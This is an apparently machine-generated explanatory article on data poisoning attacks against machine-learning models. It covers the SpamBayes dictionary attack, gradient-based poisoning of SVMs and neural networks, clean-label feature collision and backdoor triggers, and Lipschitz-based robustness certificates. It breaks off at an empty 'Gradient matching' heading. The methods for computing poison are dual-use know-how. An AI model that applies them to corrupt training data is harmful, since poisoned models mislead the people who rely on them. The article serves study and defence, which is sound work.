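# Data poisoning of supervised learners and the Lipschitz arguments for robustness

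## Training sets, poisoning attacks and Lipschitz functions

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. Models are at risk when they learn from material that strangers can write, such as incoming email, files that people upload to a virus scanner, or pages from the open web. Researchers have built such attacks since 2006. They have also looked for proofs that bound the damage an attacker with limited means can do. Several of these proofs rely on a function being Lipschitz, which means that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Whether such a proof is relevant to poisoning depends on which of three easily confused functions is Lipschitz.

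### Learning from labelled examples

Training a spam filter is an example of supervised learning. Someone collects old messages and labels each one as spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). A training procedure, called the learner, takes in the labelled messages and returns a model, which then sorts messages that nobody has labelled.

Write n for the number of examples in the training set and (x, y) for a single example. Here x is the message turned into a list of numbers, for instance a 1 for every dictionary word that occurs in it and a 0 for every word that does not, and y is the label, +1 for spam and −1 for ham. Training sets the model's parameters, θ, which fix everything the model will predict. In the simplest filter θ holds one weight per word, and the model adds up the weights of the words it finds in a message. The sum is the message's score. A positive score means spam and a negative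 one ham. (With more than two classes, the model computes a score for each and picks the highest.)

The learner also needs a measure of how wrong a score is, the loss. A common choice is the squared error, (score − y)². A spam message with a score of 0.8 then costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a ham message with the same score costs (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24. The learner searches for the θ with the lowest average loss over the n examples, usually with a penalty on large parameters:

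(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Here ℓ is the loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and λ, the regularisation strength, controls how much the penalty counts. A large λ keeps the weights small even where larger ones would fit the data better. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, suggested that the penalty might blunt poisoning because an attacker who controls some of the data gains less when θ follows the data less closely. Honest examples also lose influence. The suggestion was openly speculative.

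We train a model to have low average loss on old messages so that it will have low test error, the share of new messages it gets wrong. This relies on stationarity, the assumption that new messages come from the same distribution as the training set. An attacker who writes part of the training set deliberately breaks that assumption.

### What counts as a poisoning attack

To specify a poisoning attack one has to settle what the attacker may change, what they know, and what they want.

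The attacker may be able to add examples, alter the content of existing ones, or relabel them. The poisoning budget is described by k, the number of the n examples the attacker controls, and δ, how far they may move each one. An attacker who can insert a few messages with any text has a small k and no limit on δ, while one who can change every example slightly has k = n and a small δ. A proof of robustness against one of these attackers may give no guarantee against the other.

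*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses the term label-flip poisoning for attacks that change only the labels, and clean-label poisoning for attacks that leave the labels correct. Clean-label attacks are realistic because the attacker often can't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives a toy example of a clean-label attack. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A human checker could reasonably label the harmless message as legitimate, but a filter that records only which words occur cannot tell the two messages apart.

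Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these, but may be able to query the model. Cinà and colleagues found that in most black-box poisoning, the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, crafts poison against it, and hopes the poison also works on the target model. Their survey also considers whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong, which earlier work had left implicit. Some attacks fail without this knowledge. White-box attackers are often unrealistic, but a defence that withstands them will withstand the others.

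Poisoning attacks fall into three kinds according to the attacker's aim. An availability attack raises the model's overall error until people stop using it. A targeted attack changes the model's predictions on chosen test inputs and leaves its other predictions unchanged. A backdoor attack makes the model behave in a chosen way only when the test input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, so the attacker must be able to alter test inputs as well as the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that routinely monitoring accuracy usually exposes an availability attack because the damage is broad. Targeted and backdoor attacks can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged.

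The discussion above does not cover evasion, in which someone changes the test input of a trained model. For example, a spammer might misspell "Viagra" to get past a filter. This leaves the filter's parameters θ unchanged and does not affect other people's mail. Poisoning changes θ, so it can change how the filter treats messages that the attacker never touched.

Accidental label noise is harder to tell apart from poisoning by looking at the data. If a tired annotator files a newsletter under spam, the training set contains a wrong label that an attacker might equally have put there. Accidents happen regardless of their effect on the learner, whereas an attacker looks for the k changes that do the most damage. A proof that covers the worst k changes therefore covers any k accidents of the same size, but a proof about random noise does not cover an attack. Barreno and colleagues explained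 in 2010 that robust statistics, the study of procedures that tolerate contaminated data, likewise treats contamination of unknown origin as adversarial in order to bound its effect.

### Artists and activists

People also poison their own data. Artists who object to AI companies training on their pictures can run the files through Glaze or Nightshade before posting them. Both programs come from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, and both alter pixels in ways that the eye hardly notices. Glaze protects an individual artist's style. A model might mistake a photorealistic drawing for modern abstract art, and so fail to learn how the artist draws. Nightshade is meant for many artists to use together to damage the model itself, so that a request for a cow in space might produce a picture of a handbag. The French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime* reports nearly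 nine million downloads of the two programs.

Nightshade is poisoning by any reading of the definition. The treated images supply k, the need to stay inconspicuous limits δ, and the user wants the trained model to err. Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so the terms "example" and "label" apply well enough. It is still poisoning when the artist owns the picture. Glaze is a more borderline case. Its user wants the model to fail only at imitating them, which makes it a narrow targeted attack if the company wanted the model to have that ability. But the artist could cause much the same failure without poisoning anything by keeping the picture offline.

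Activists have gone further. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported in January on a project that gives website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which makes it an availability attack, with k as large as volunteers can make it. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) describes ShieldFont, a typeface that its designers intend to pollute unauthorised training. The program iocaine, which feeds invented text to scrapers, is harder to classify. According to *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026), the hope is that scraping will become unprofitable. If a company detects and discards the invented text, no model errs, but the tool may still have worked by making clean data more expensive.

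Whether data poisoning is justified is a separate dispute. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* sets out the case for treating it as legitimate protest, while noting that US and UK computer-misuse law may apply. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* objects that it could harm bystanders, since hospitals and banks often run models with narrower training data and fewer checks. A guarantee in terms of k and δ does not depend on who made the changes or why.

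### The early taxonomy and the SpamBayes attack

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In the same year, Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that later work still builds on. It classifies attacks by influence, security violation and specificity. Influence separates causative attacks, such as data poisoning, which work through the training data, from exploratory attacks, such as evasion, which probe or get past the finished model without affecting its training. Security violation separates integrity attacks, which get something harmful past the system, from availability attacks, which make the system unusable. Specificity ranges from one chosen input to any input.

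The 2010 article worked through the combinations with spam examples and modeled the contest as a game in which the defender first commits to a learner and the attacker then chooses the data. The article and the spam experiments behind it tied "availability" mainly to false positives, so blocking a single legitimate email, now called a targeted attack, counted as an availability attack.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains its filter about once a week on the mail it receives. The attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and every attack email enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

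SpamBayes scores each word between 0 and 1 by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of ham. Suppose a training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "invoice" occurs in 50 ham messages and 5 spam messages. The shares are 1% and 0.1%, so the word's score is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, which is a strong sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker then sends 101 emails that each contain an entire dictionary, "invoice" occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, about 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.68. The score of a word that 40% of both kinds contain would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51. The attack works through less common words because the attacker's emails can outnumber the original messages that contain them.

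The filter then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, combines up to 150 of the most informative scores, and labels the message ham, spam or "unsure". When most of the vocabulary is suspect, the filter misclassifies legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues tried a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. Attacks did more damage in smaller inboxes. In the 2010 article, which used inboxes of about 1,000 messages, a Usenet attack making up 1% of the training set reduced the share of ham correctly classified from 97% to 47%.

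A variant, the focused attack, targets a single email that the attacker expects the victim to receive. For example, a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid might send the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. With 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who correctly guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification for 60% of the 20 targets.

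The 1% figure somewhat understates how much text the attack added. When the Usenet version used 204 attack emails, 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. In the terms above, k was small and δ was enormous, so any guarantee that counts poisoned examples has to specify what each of them may contain. Although NIST classes the attack as white-box, an attacker using the dictionary version needs none of the victim's mail and has to know only the victim's language and, in general terms, how such filters score words. Later attackers computed their poison by optimisation, first against support vector machines and then against neural networks, where they also planted hidden triggers.

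### Lipschitz functions

A 1% change in the training set moved the score of "invoice" from 0.09 to 0.68. A Lipschitz bound with a small enough constant rules out jumps of that sort, for whichever function it covers. A function g is Lipschitz if there is some number c such that, for every pair of inputs a and b,

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ c × (distance between a and b).

The smallest c that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. For g(x) = 3x + 1 it is 3, so moving the input by 0.2 anywhere on the line moves the output by 0.6. For g(x) = x² no c works on the whole line. Going from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.21, a ratio of 2.1, but going from 100 to 100.1 raises it by 20.01, a ratio of about 200. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the same function is Lipschitz with constant 2. Many proofs assume this kind of restriction on the data, which holds only if someone enforces it before an attacker's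 example reaches the learner.

A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. A spam filter's label jumps from ham to spam when the score crosses zero, however small the change in the score. Lipschitz arguments therefore apply to the score or the loss, and conclusions about the label follow from those results.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures distance. For example, the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ has a constant of 5 under ordinary straight-line distance, 7 if distance means the larger of the two coordinate changes, and 4 if it means their sum. Published constants are comparable only if they use the same distance.

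### Three maps

A toy spam filter that counts exclamation marks shows what can go wrong. Its training set has three ham messages with 1, 2 and 3 marks and three spam messages with 7, 8 and 9. The learner averages the counts in each class, giving 2 for ham and 8 for spam, and sets a threshold θ halfway between them, at 5. The score of a message with x marks is x − θ.

With θ fixed, adding one mark to a test input raises its score by exactly one, so the map from input to score has Lipschitz constant 1. This constant, written L from here on, is the input sensitivity. A message with 6 marks has a score of 1 and counts as spam. Its margin, the distance of its score from zero, is also 1, so a spammer must remove at least one mark to bring the score down to zero. This bound applies to evasion, since it takes the trained model as given.

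The map from a training example to its loss also keeps θ fixed, but its output measures the error on that example. A Lipschitz constant for the score is not automatically one for the loss. With squared error and θ = 5, a spam message with 7 marks has a loss of (2 − 1)² = 1, and one with 24 marks has a loss of (19 − 1)² = 324. The loss grows ever more steeply, so it has no Lipschitz constant unless the number of marks is capped. With a cap of 10, the constant is 12. L refers to the loss only where stated. A Lipschitz bound on the loss limits how much the loss of a given θ can change when an attacker edits the training examples, but it does not determine which θ the learner will choose after the edit. Suppose two settings of θ have average losses of 0.500 and 0.501. Changing each by 0.001 can reverse their order, and the learner then switches from one setting to the other, however far apart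 they are.

Poisoning acts through the map from training set to θ. If the attacker adds one spam message with 24 marks, so that n = 7 and k = 1, the spam average rises from 8 to 12 and the threshold from 5 to 7. The message with 6 marks now scores −1 and passes as ham, even though the input sensitivity is still 1. A poison message with 40 marks would raise the threshold to 9, and adding more marks would raise it without limit.

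Training sensitivity is how far the learned parameters, or the resulting predictions, can move when the training set changes by a given amount. Like any Lipschitz constant, it depends on how distance is measured, in this case between whole training sets. If the distance is the number of examples that differ, the toy learner's sensitivity has no finite bound, as the single message with 24 marks suggests. If the attacker must instead keep the number of examples fixed and move each by at most δ, each class average moves by at most δ, and so does θ.

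Robustness to poisoning also doesn't imply robustness to small changes in the test input. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same θ has a training sensitivity of zero, so poisoning can't affect it. But if its score is 1,000 times the number of marks minus some constant, adding one mark to a test message changes the score by 1,000.

Statisticians studied how estimates depend on data long before spam filters came under attack. Barreno and colleagues drew on two of their measures in 2010. The breakdown point is the level of contamination at which an attacker can move the result arbitrarily far, and the influence function measures the impact of contamination on the result. A single extreme value can move an average arbitrarily far. If the toy learner had used medians, the message with 24 marks would have moved the threshold from 5 to 5.25, and one with 24 million marks would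 have moved it no further. The 2010 article also cites 2004 work by Christmann and Steinwart showing that certain losses, combined with proper regularisation, keep the influence function bounded. Inspecting a finished model's sensitivity to its inputs cannot replace such results, because they concern how the learner responds to its training data.

A bound on the change in θ does not by itself bound the change in predictions. In the toy filter, the score changes by exactly as much as the threshold, so bounding one bounds the other. In a large model, a small change in θ may produce a large change in the score of a particular message, so a proof must also bound how much the score of a fixed test input can change as the parameters change.

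## How an attacker computes a poison for a support vector machine

Nelson and colleagues' 2008 attack on SpamBayes used a dictionary and required no calculus. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) instead optimises the position of a single poisoned example. The attacker moves the example a little, retrains the model, and works out which way to move it next. This is possible because a support vector machine's training equations show how the trained model changes when one training example shifts.

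### The support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) for two classes gives an example the score f(x) = w·x + b, a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. The weights w and the constant b together make up θ. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). An example on the correct side with a margin of 1 or more costs nothing, and below that the loss rises in a straight line. Training minimises

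½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

The constant C sets how much the losses count relative to the penalty on large weights. Dividing the objective by Cn gives the regularised average loss described earlier, with λ = 1/(Cn) and no penalty on b. A larger C therefore means weaker regularisation.

In the toy filter, the ham messages have 1, 2 and 3 exclamation marks and the spam messages have 7, 8 and 9. Training an SVM with C = 1 gives w = 0.5 and b = −2.5. The ham message with 3 marks scores −1, the spam message with 7 scores +1, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 5. Adding a spam message with 24 marks moved the averaging learner's threshold from 5 to 7, but it doesn't change the SVM, because the message scores 9.5 and its loss is zero.

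The optimal weights have the form w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where αᵢ is a number between 0 and C that training assigns to each example. An example on the correct side with a margin above 1 has α = 0, so it drops out of the sum. Biggio and colleagues call such an example a reserve point. All the others are support vectors. A margin support vector has a margin of exactly 1, like the messages with 3 and 7 marks, and its α can be anywhere from 0 to C. An error support vector has a margin below 1 or lies on the wrong side, and its α equals C.

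No α exceeds C because the hinge loss is Lipschitz in the score, with constant 1. However wrong the score already is, one more unit of error adds only one unit of loss. A single example can therefore contribute at most C‖x‖ to w, which is a fixed limit only if ‖x‖ is also bounded.

### Moving one point uphill

The attacker in the 2012 paper knows the training data and the learner, and may add one example, (x_c, y_c). They choose its label at the start and keep it fixed. They also draw a separate validation set from the same distribution, and look for the x_c that maximises

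V(x_c) = Σ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ))

The sum is over the validation examples, and f is the SVM retrained with the poison included. The attacker uses the hinge loss instead of the number of misclassified examples because most small moves of x_c would leave that number unchanged, so the attacker couldn't tell which direction to move x_c.

Suppose the attacker adds a message labelled spam that contains x_c marks to the toy filter's training set, and the filter is retrained. If x_c is between about 4.4 and 7, the poison and the ham message with 3 marks are the only support vectors. The threshold is then (3 + x_c)/2, so removing one mark from the poison lowers it by half a mark. Above 7, the poison is a reserve point and the threshold stays at 5. Below about 4.4, the poison's α reaches C and a different formula applies. The threshold varies smoothly with x_c within each range, and its slope changes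 abruptly only where an example passes from one group to another.

The same holds with hundreds of features. Suppose the poison is an error support vector, so that its own weight α_c is stuck at C, and the attacker moves it very slightly in some direction. Reserve points keep α = 0 and the other error support vectors keep α = C. Only b and the weights of the margin support vectors can respond, and they must do so in a way that keeps the solution optimal. Every margin support vector must still have a margin of exactly 1, and the weighted labels Σ αᵢ yᵢ must still add up to zero. Writing a prime for a rate of change, S for the set of margin support vectors and Qᵢⱼ for yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), these two requirements become

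Q_SS α′ + y_S b′ = −α_c Q′_Sc

y_S · α′ = 0

This is a system of linear equations with as many equations as unknowns. The attacker solves it for α′ and b′, and can then predict how the score of any validation example will change. For an example k that currently has a positive loss, the loss changes at the rate

−(Q_kS α′ + yₖ b′ + α_c Q′_kc)

The last term is the direct effect of moving the poison, which is part of the sum that defines w. The first two terms describe how the margin support vectors and b adjust in response. Adding up these rates over the validation set gives the gradient of V, the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest. The data enter only through dot products between pairs of examples, so replacing xᵢ·xⱼ with another similarity function, called a kernel, extends the attack to SVMs with curved boundaries.

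The attacker copies an example from the class they want to damage and flips its label. They retrain the SVM with the copy included, compute the gradient, and move the copy a small fixed distance along it. They repeat these steps until the validation loss no longer rises appreciably. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while every example stays in its group. If the copy starts as a reserve point, its α_c is 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops immediately.

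This climb may not reach the worst possible poison, because V can have several peaks. Biggio and colleagues checked it by brute force on a two-dimensional problem with 25 training points per class, retraining the SVM for every position of the poison on a grid. The climb ended at a reasonably good local peak. With a linear kernel, it stopped at a corner of the box they had drawn around the data, because the loss kept growing as the poison moved outwards. The attack on a linear SVM therefore has no finite optimum unless the size of x is bounded.

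### One digit in a hundred

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs with C = 1 to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images and each validation set had 500. Adding a single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

The first step of each run serves as a control, because the poison is then just a randomly chosen image with its label flipped. The optimised image did much more damage than the flip alone. Optimisation also straightened the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1, making the digit look more like a 1, and added a ring of noise around the edge of a 4 labelled as a 0.

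The 15–20% figure comes from the paper's "exemplary runs", one for each pair of digits. In other experiments, which used more poison and averaged over many random training sets, the error grew steadily with the share of poison but varied a lot from run to run. The setting also favours the attacker, because a linear SVM on these images has 784 weights and only 100 clean examples to constrain them. This leaves many directions in which one odd image can easily shift the weights.

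The paper lists further limits. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the training data, which is "generally, an unrealistic assumption", though an attacker could collect similar data and compute the poison on that. The attacker must also control the label, which the SpamBayes attack did not require. Finally, the attack returns a list of feature values, which the attacker must turn into a real object. This is easy for digits, since the features are the pixels, but it is much harder to construct a working email or program with prescribed features.

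### The attacker's problem and the learner's problem

Behind the SVM attack lies a more general problem with two levels. The attacker chooses poison to maximise some objective A, but A depends on parameters that the learner chooses by solving a problem of its own:

maximise A(θ̂) over the allowed poison, where θ̂ minimises the training objective on the poisoned data

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) gave this formulation for a broad family of learners. Their attacker weighs the distance between the learned model and the desired one against the effort of changing the data.

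The form of the poison depends on how the attacker measures effort. Mei and Zhu took 101 yearly records of the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen. A straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.1 days per year, a sign of warming, and the fictitious attacker wants to make it flat. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters every year's value a little. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, it makes one large change, at the end of the series, and leaves the other 100 values as they were. Both attacks flatten the line, but the first has a poisoning budget of k = n and a small δ, while the second has k = 1 and a large δ.

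Problems with two levels are NP-hard in general, so no efficient method solves them all. Mei and Zhu required the learner's objective to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and the data to be continuous. The attacker can then replace "θ̂ minimises the training objective" with the equations that hold at the minimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. Without constraints on θ, these just state that the gradient of the training objective, F, is zero. It must remain zero when the poison moves, and differentiating that requirement gives

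dθ̂/dx_c = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇F)/∂x_c

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to θ. It measures how sharply the training objective curves upwards around the minimum. For example, a learner can average n numbers by minimising half their mean squared distance from θ. H is then 1, the other factor is −1/n, and the formula correctly gives 1/n as the effect on θ̂ of moving one number by one unit. This technique is called implicit differentiation because it gives the slope of θ̂ without a formula for θ̂. The linear equations for the SVM are a special case of it.

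Mei and Zhu used the technique to steer models towards particular targets. In one test, the attacker wanted an SVM to rate wines by alcohol alone. The computed attack achieved this with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack that moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model. In another test, the attacker made a spam filter ignore the word "credit" with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's counts from the data.

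### Larger models

Implicit differentiation takes more computation as models grow, because for p parameters H has p² entries and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the inversion. Influence functions, borrowed from robust statistics, estimate how θ̂ would change if one training example counted slightly more or had slightly different features. The formula uses H⁻¹ only in a product with a vector, which iterative methods can approximate without building H. Koh and Liang point out that the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack.

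They also found that, for a linear SVM trained on digits, the kink in the hinge loss made the raw formula badly overestimate the effect of removing a training example. The hinge loss is straight on either side of its kink, so its second derivative doesn't reflect how near an example is to changing groups. When they rounded off the kink very slightly in the calculation, but left the trained SVM as it was, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of actual retraining.

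Koh and Liang took a neural network that had already learned to recognise images, froze all but its last layer, and trained that layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of the 591 separately, with its own poisoned training set, by looking for an imperceptible change to one training image that would flip the prediction while leaving the training image's label alone. They succeeded for 57%. With two altered images they flipped 77%, and with ten they flipped all but one. The changes were so small that they disappear when pixel values are rounded to the usual 8 bits, so an attacker would have to deliver images at a higher precision than ordinary files provide.

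The pixels of a poisoned image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. After the frozen layers, the image's features had moved by about as much as that average distance. Only the last layer learns, and it trains on these features, so the poison was a large change to its input. A guarantee for such a learner in terms of δ has to specify whether δ measures changes in pixels or in features, and converting one into the other requires a Lipschitz constant for the frozen layers.

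Implicit differentiation is valid only if the learner has reached a minimum, and people usually stop training neural networks before that. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) drops this requirement by treating training as a fixed number of update steps and differentiating through them. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient from θ, so a change in the poison alters every step a little, and the chain rule adds up the effects. Going through the steps from last to first reduces the computation, but it requires the value of θ at every step. To save memory, the method recovers these values by running the updates in reverse.

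On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, this attack pushed the error of two linear classifiers up to 30% when poison made up 15% of the training data. The error of a small neural network reached 25%. Less than 6% poison almost doubled the error of a linear classifier of all ten digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, adding 10 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. Its error hardly changed. The same attack on a linear classifier raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

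This did not show that deep networks resist poisoning. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note that plain stochastic gradient descent cannot be run backwards exactly, and that rounding errors make this harder. Their algorithm instead saves a few checkpoints and repeats parts of the training as needed, which gives exact gradients even for models with billions of parameters. At first, with standard training procedures, these gradients were often infinite, and following them brought no improvement.

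The cause was a lack of smoothness. A function is smooth in this sense if its gradient is Lipschitz, so the gradient changes little between nearby training sets. Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by, for example, widening the network and scaling down its final output, which lowered accuracy slightly. Poisoning 2.5% of the training images then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. But they chose the smoother training procedure themselves, and a real attacker would have to work with whatever procedure the victim uses.

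### Attacks where the gradient does not exist

Some learners must satisfy constraints, such as a model of traffic at a junction that has to respect limits on how long a light stays green. When the data shift enough for a constraint to start or stop binding, the rate at which the solution changes can jump, as it does for the toy SVM's threshold when the poison passes 7 marks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack for such learners in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (ITS stands for intelligent transportation systems).

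Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a learner whose solution is |x| when its data is the single number x. The attacker wants to maximise x + 2|x| and starts from zero, where |x| has a corner and no gradient exists. Moving right gains 3 per unit and moving left gains 1, so the attacker should move right. They call such a one-sided slope a semi-derivative. They use a known theorem to show that the solution is locally unique, is Lipschitz in the data, and has a semi-derivative in every direction, provided the constraints and the curvature of the training objective meet certain conditions. The attacker computes the semi-derivative by solving a small auxiliary optimisation problem, then repeatedly picks the change to the data that brings the learned model closest to a chosen target.

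The paper proves that this procedure converges if some allowed dataset produces the target exactly, the solution is uniformly Lipschitz in the data, and the squared distance G between the learned model and the target is strongly convex as a function of the data. Strong convexity means that G curves upwards in every direction by at least some positive σ. If M is an upper bound on this curvature, each step multiplies the gap between G and its minimum by at most 1 − σ/M.

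Strong convexity is a demanding assumption. Wang and colleagues justify it by their use of a squared distance, but that makes G strongly convex in the learned model, and the map from data to model can destroy the property. For an SVM, it does so whenever the attacker may move a reserve point, because the model then doesn't change and G is flat. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the attack worked in the paper's own experiment, which targeted an SVM that predicts lane changes from a car's sideways speed and its distance to the car ahead. Slight changes to four data points made the SVM give the two features equal weight, while a gradient attack stalled after a few steps. The paper assumes full knowledge of the data and the learner, and it leaves neural networks, which may have many solutions for the same data, to future work.

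### The same equations in a defender's hands

A defender can use the formula for dθ̂/dx_c to bound the effect of a small change to the poison. If the loss is convex and the learner adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², then every eigenvalue of H is at least λ, so H⁻¹ magnifies any vector by at most 1/λ. Strong regularisation thus dampens the effect of any small change to the data, including the attacker's best one. Similar reasoning bounds how far a whole poisoning budget, rather than a single small step, can move the parameters. Koh and Liang suggest a more modest use, in which a developer computes the influence of each training example to see how exposed the model is.

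Poisoning a learner is easier than certifying its robustness, however. The attacker can improve a poison using only the slope at the current training set, and if a prediction is wrong, only has to retrain again. A certificate has to cover every training set within the budget, including those in which many examples have changed groups. A failed attack does not prove that a learner is robust, as the early results on convolutional networks showed. Mei and Zhu also rejected learners built to withstand altered test inputs as a defence, because such learners assume clean training data.

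Defenders have since adopted the attacker's technique of replacing training with its optimality conditions. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) applies it to kernel SVMs and obtains a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which good commercial solvers exist. If the solver proves that no allowed poison can flip a prediction, that prediction is certified. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) does the same for attackers who can only flip labels.

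In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) wrote the poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack. The solver also computes an upper bound on the harm any such attack could do, which serves as a certificate. If the best attack found does as much harm as the bound allows, it is optimal, and the defender knows the exact worst case. In a test on a linear SVM with 100 training points, the solver reached this result within the one-hour limit only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. For larger budgets it still returned a valid certificate, but a gap remained between the bound and the harm done by the best attack it had found.

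## Poisoning neural networks with correctly labelled examples and hidden triggers

The attack on the support vector machine relies on training having a single optimum, which moves predictably when one example moves. A neural network's training objective has many minima, and the learner ends up near one that depends on the random starting values of θ, the order of the examples, and the random crops and flips that most image learners apply. An attacker who can't predict these choices has no single θ̂ to differentiate.

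Muñoz-González and colleagues had differentiated through the whole training run. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable for deep networks. By their count, even MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiated through only a few steps at a time and averaged over 24 networks, took as much computation as almost 9,000 passes through the training data. Attackers therefore looked for objectives that they could compute from one trained network, or for poison that needed no optimisation. Most also stopped trying to raise the overall error and targeted chosen test inputs.

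The success of these attacks depends on how much of the network the victim trains. Cinà and colleagues distinguish training from scratch, where the victim trains every layer from random initial values, from fine-tuning, where the victim downloads a trained network and adapts it, often by training only the last layer. In a third setting, the victim pays someone else to train the network, and that person may be the attacker.

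### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked fine-tuning first. Write φ(x) for the features of image x, the numbers that the frozen layers pass to the last one. The attacker picks a target t, such as a photo of a fish that the victim will later classify, and a base image b from the class they want the model to predict, such as a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

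‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term draws the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker repeatedly takes a gradient step to reduce the first term and then moves the image part of the way back towards b. A human checker sees a dog and labels it as one. When the learner fits the last layer, it has to put the finished poison's features, φ(p), on the dog side of the boundary, and the fish's features are very close to φ(p).

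Shafahi and colleagues tried this on the dog and fish task that Koh and Liang had used, where one altered image had flipped 57% of predictions. They attacked 1,099 test images in turn, adding a single poison to 1,800 clean images each time, and every attack succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. Every attack still succeeded when they limited the change in each pixel to 2/255 of the brightness range. The conditions favoured the attack, though, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801) and could therefore fit them all, including the poison.

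If φ were Lipschitz with constant c, a poison within distance δ of the base would have features within cδ of the base's features, so it could not match a target whose features are further away than that. This bound would therefore limit the attack, but only while φ stays frozen and only against poisons that work by feature collision.

A single poison failed when the learner retrained all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues made a poisoned frog whose features matched those of an airplane in CIFAR-10. Retraining changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were. To prevent this separation, they made about 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. This made the network classify a target bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The blend alone can shift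 a pixel by up to 76 brightness steps, so these poisons no longer have a small δ.

The attacker also has to know φ, and victims use different networks. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) therefore computes the poisons against several networks at once. Its convex polytope attack chooses poisons so that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. If a linear last layer classifies every poison as a dog, it must also classify the target as a dog, because the target's scores are the same weighted average of the poisons' scores.

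### Gradient matching

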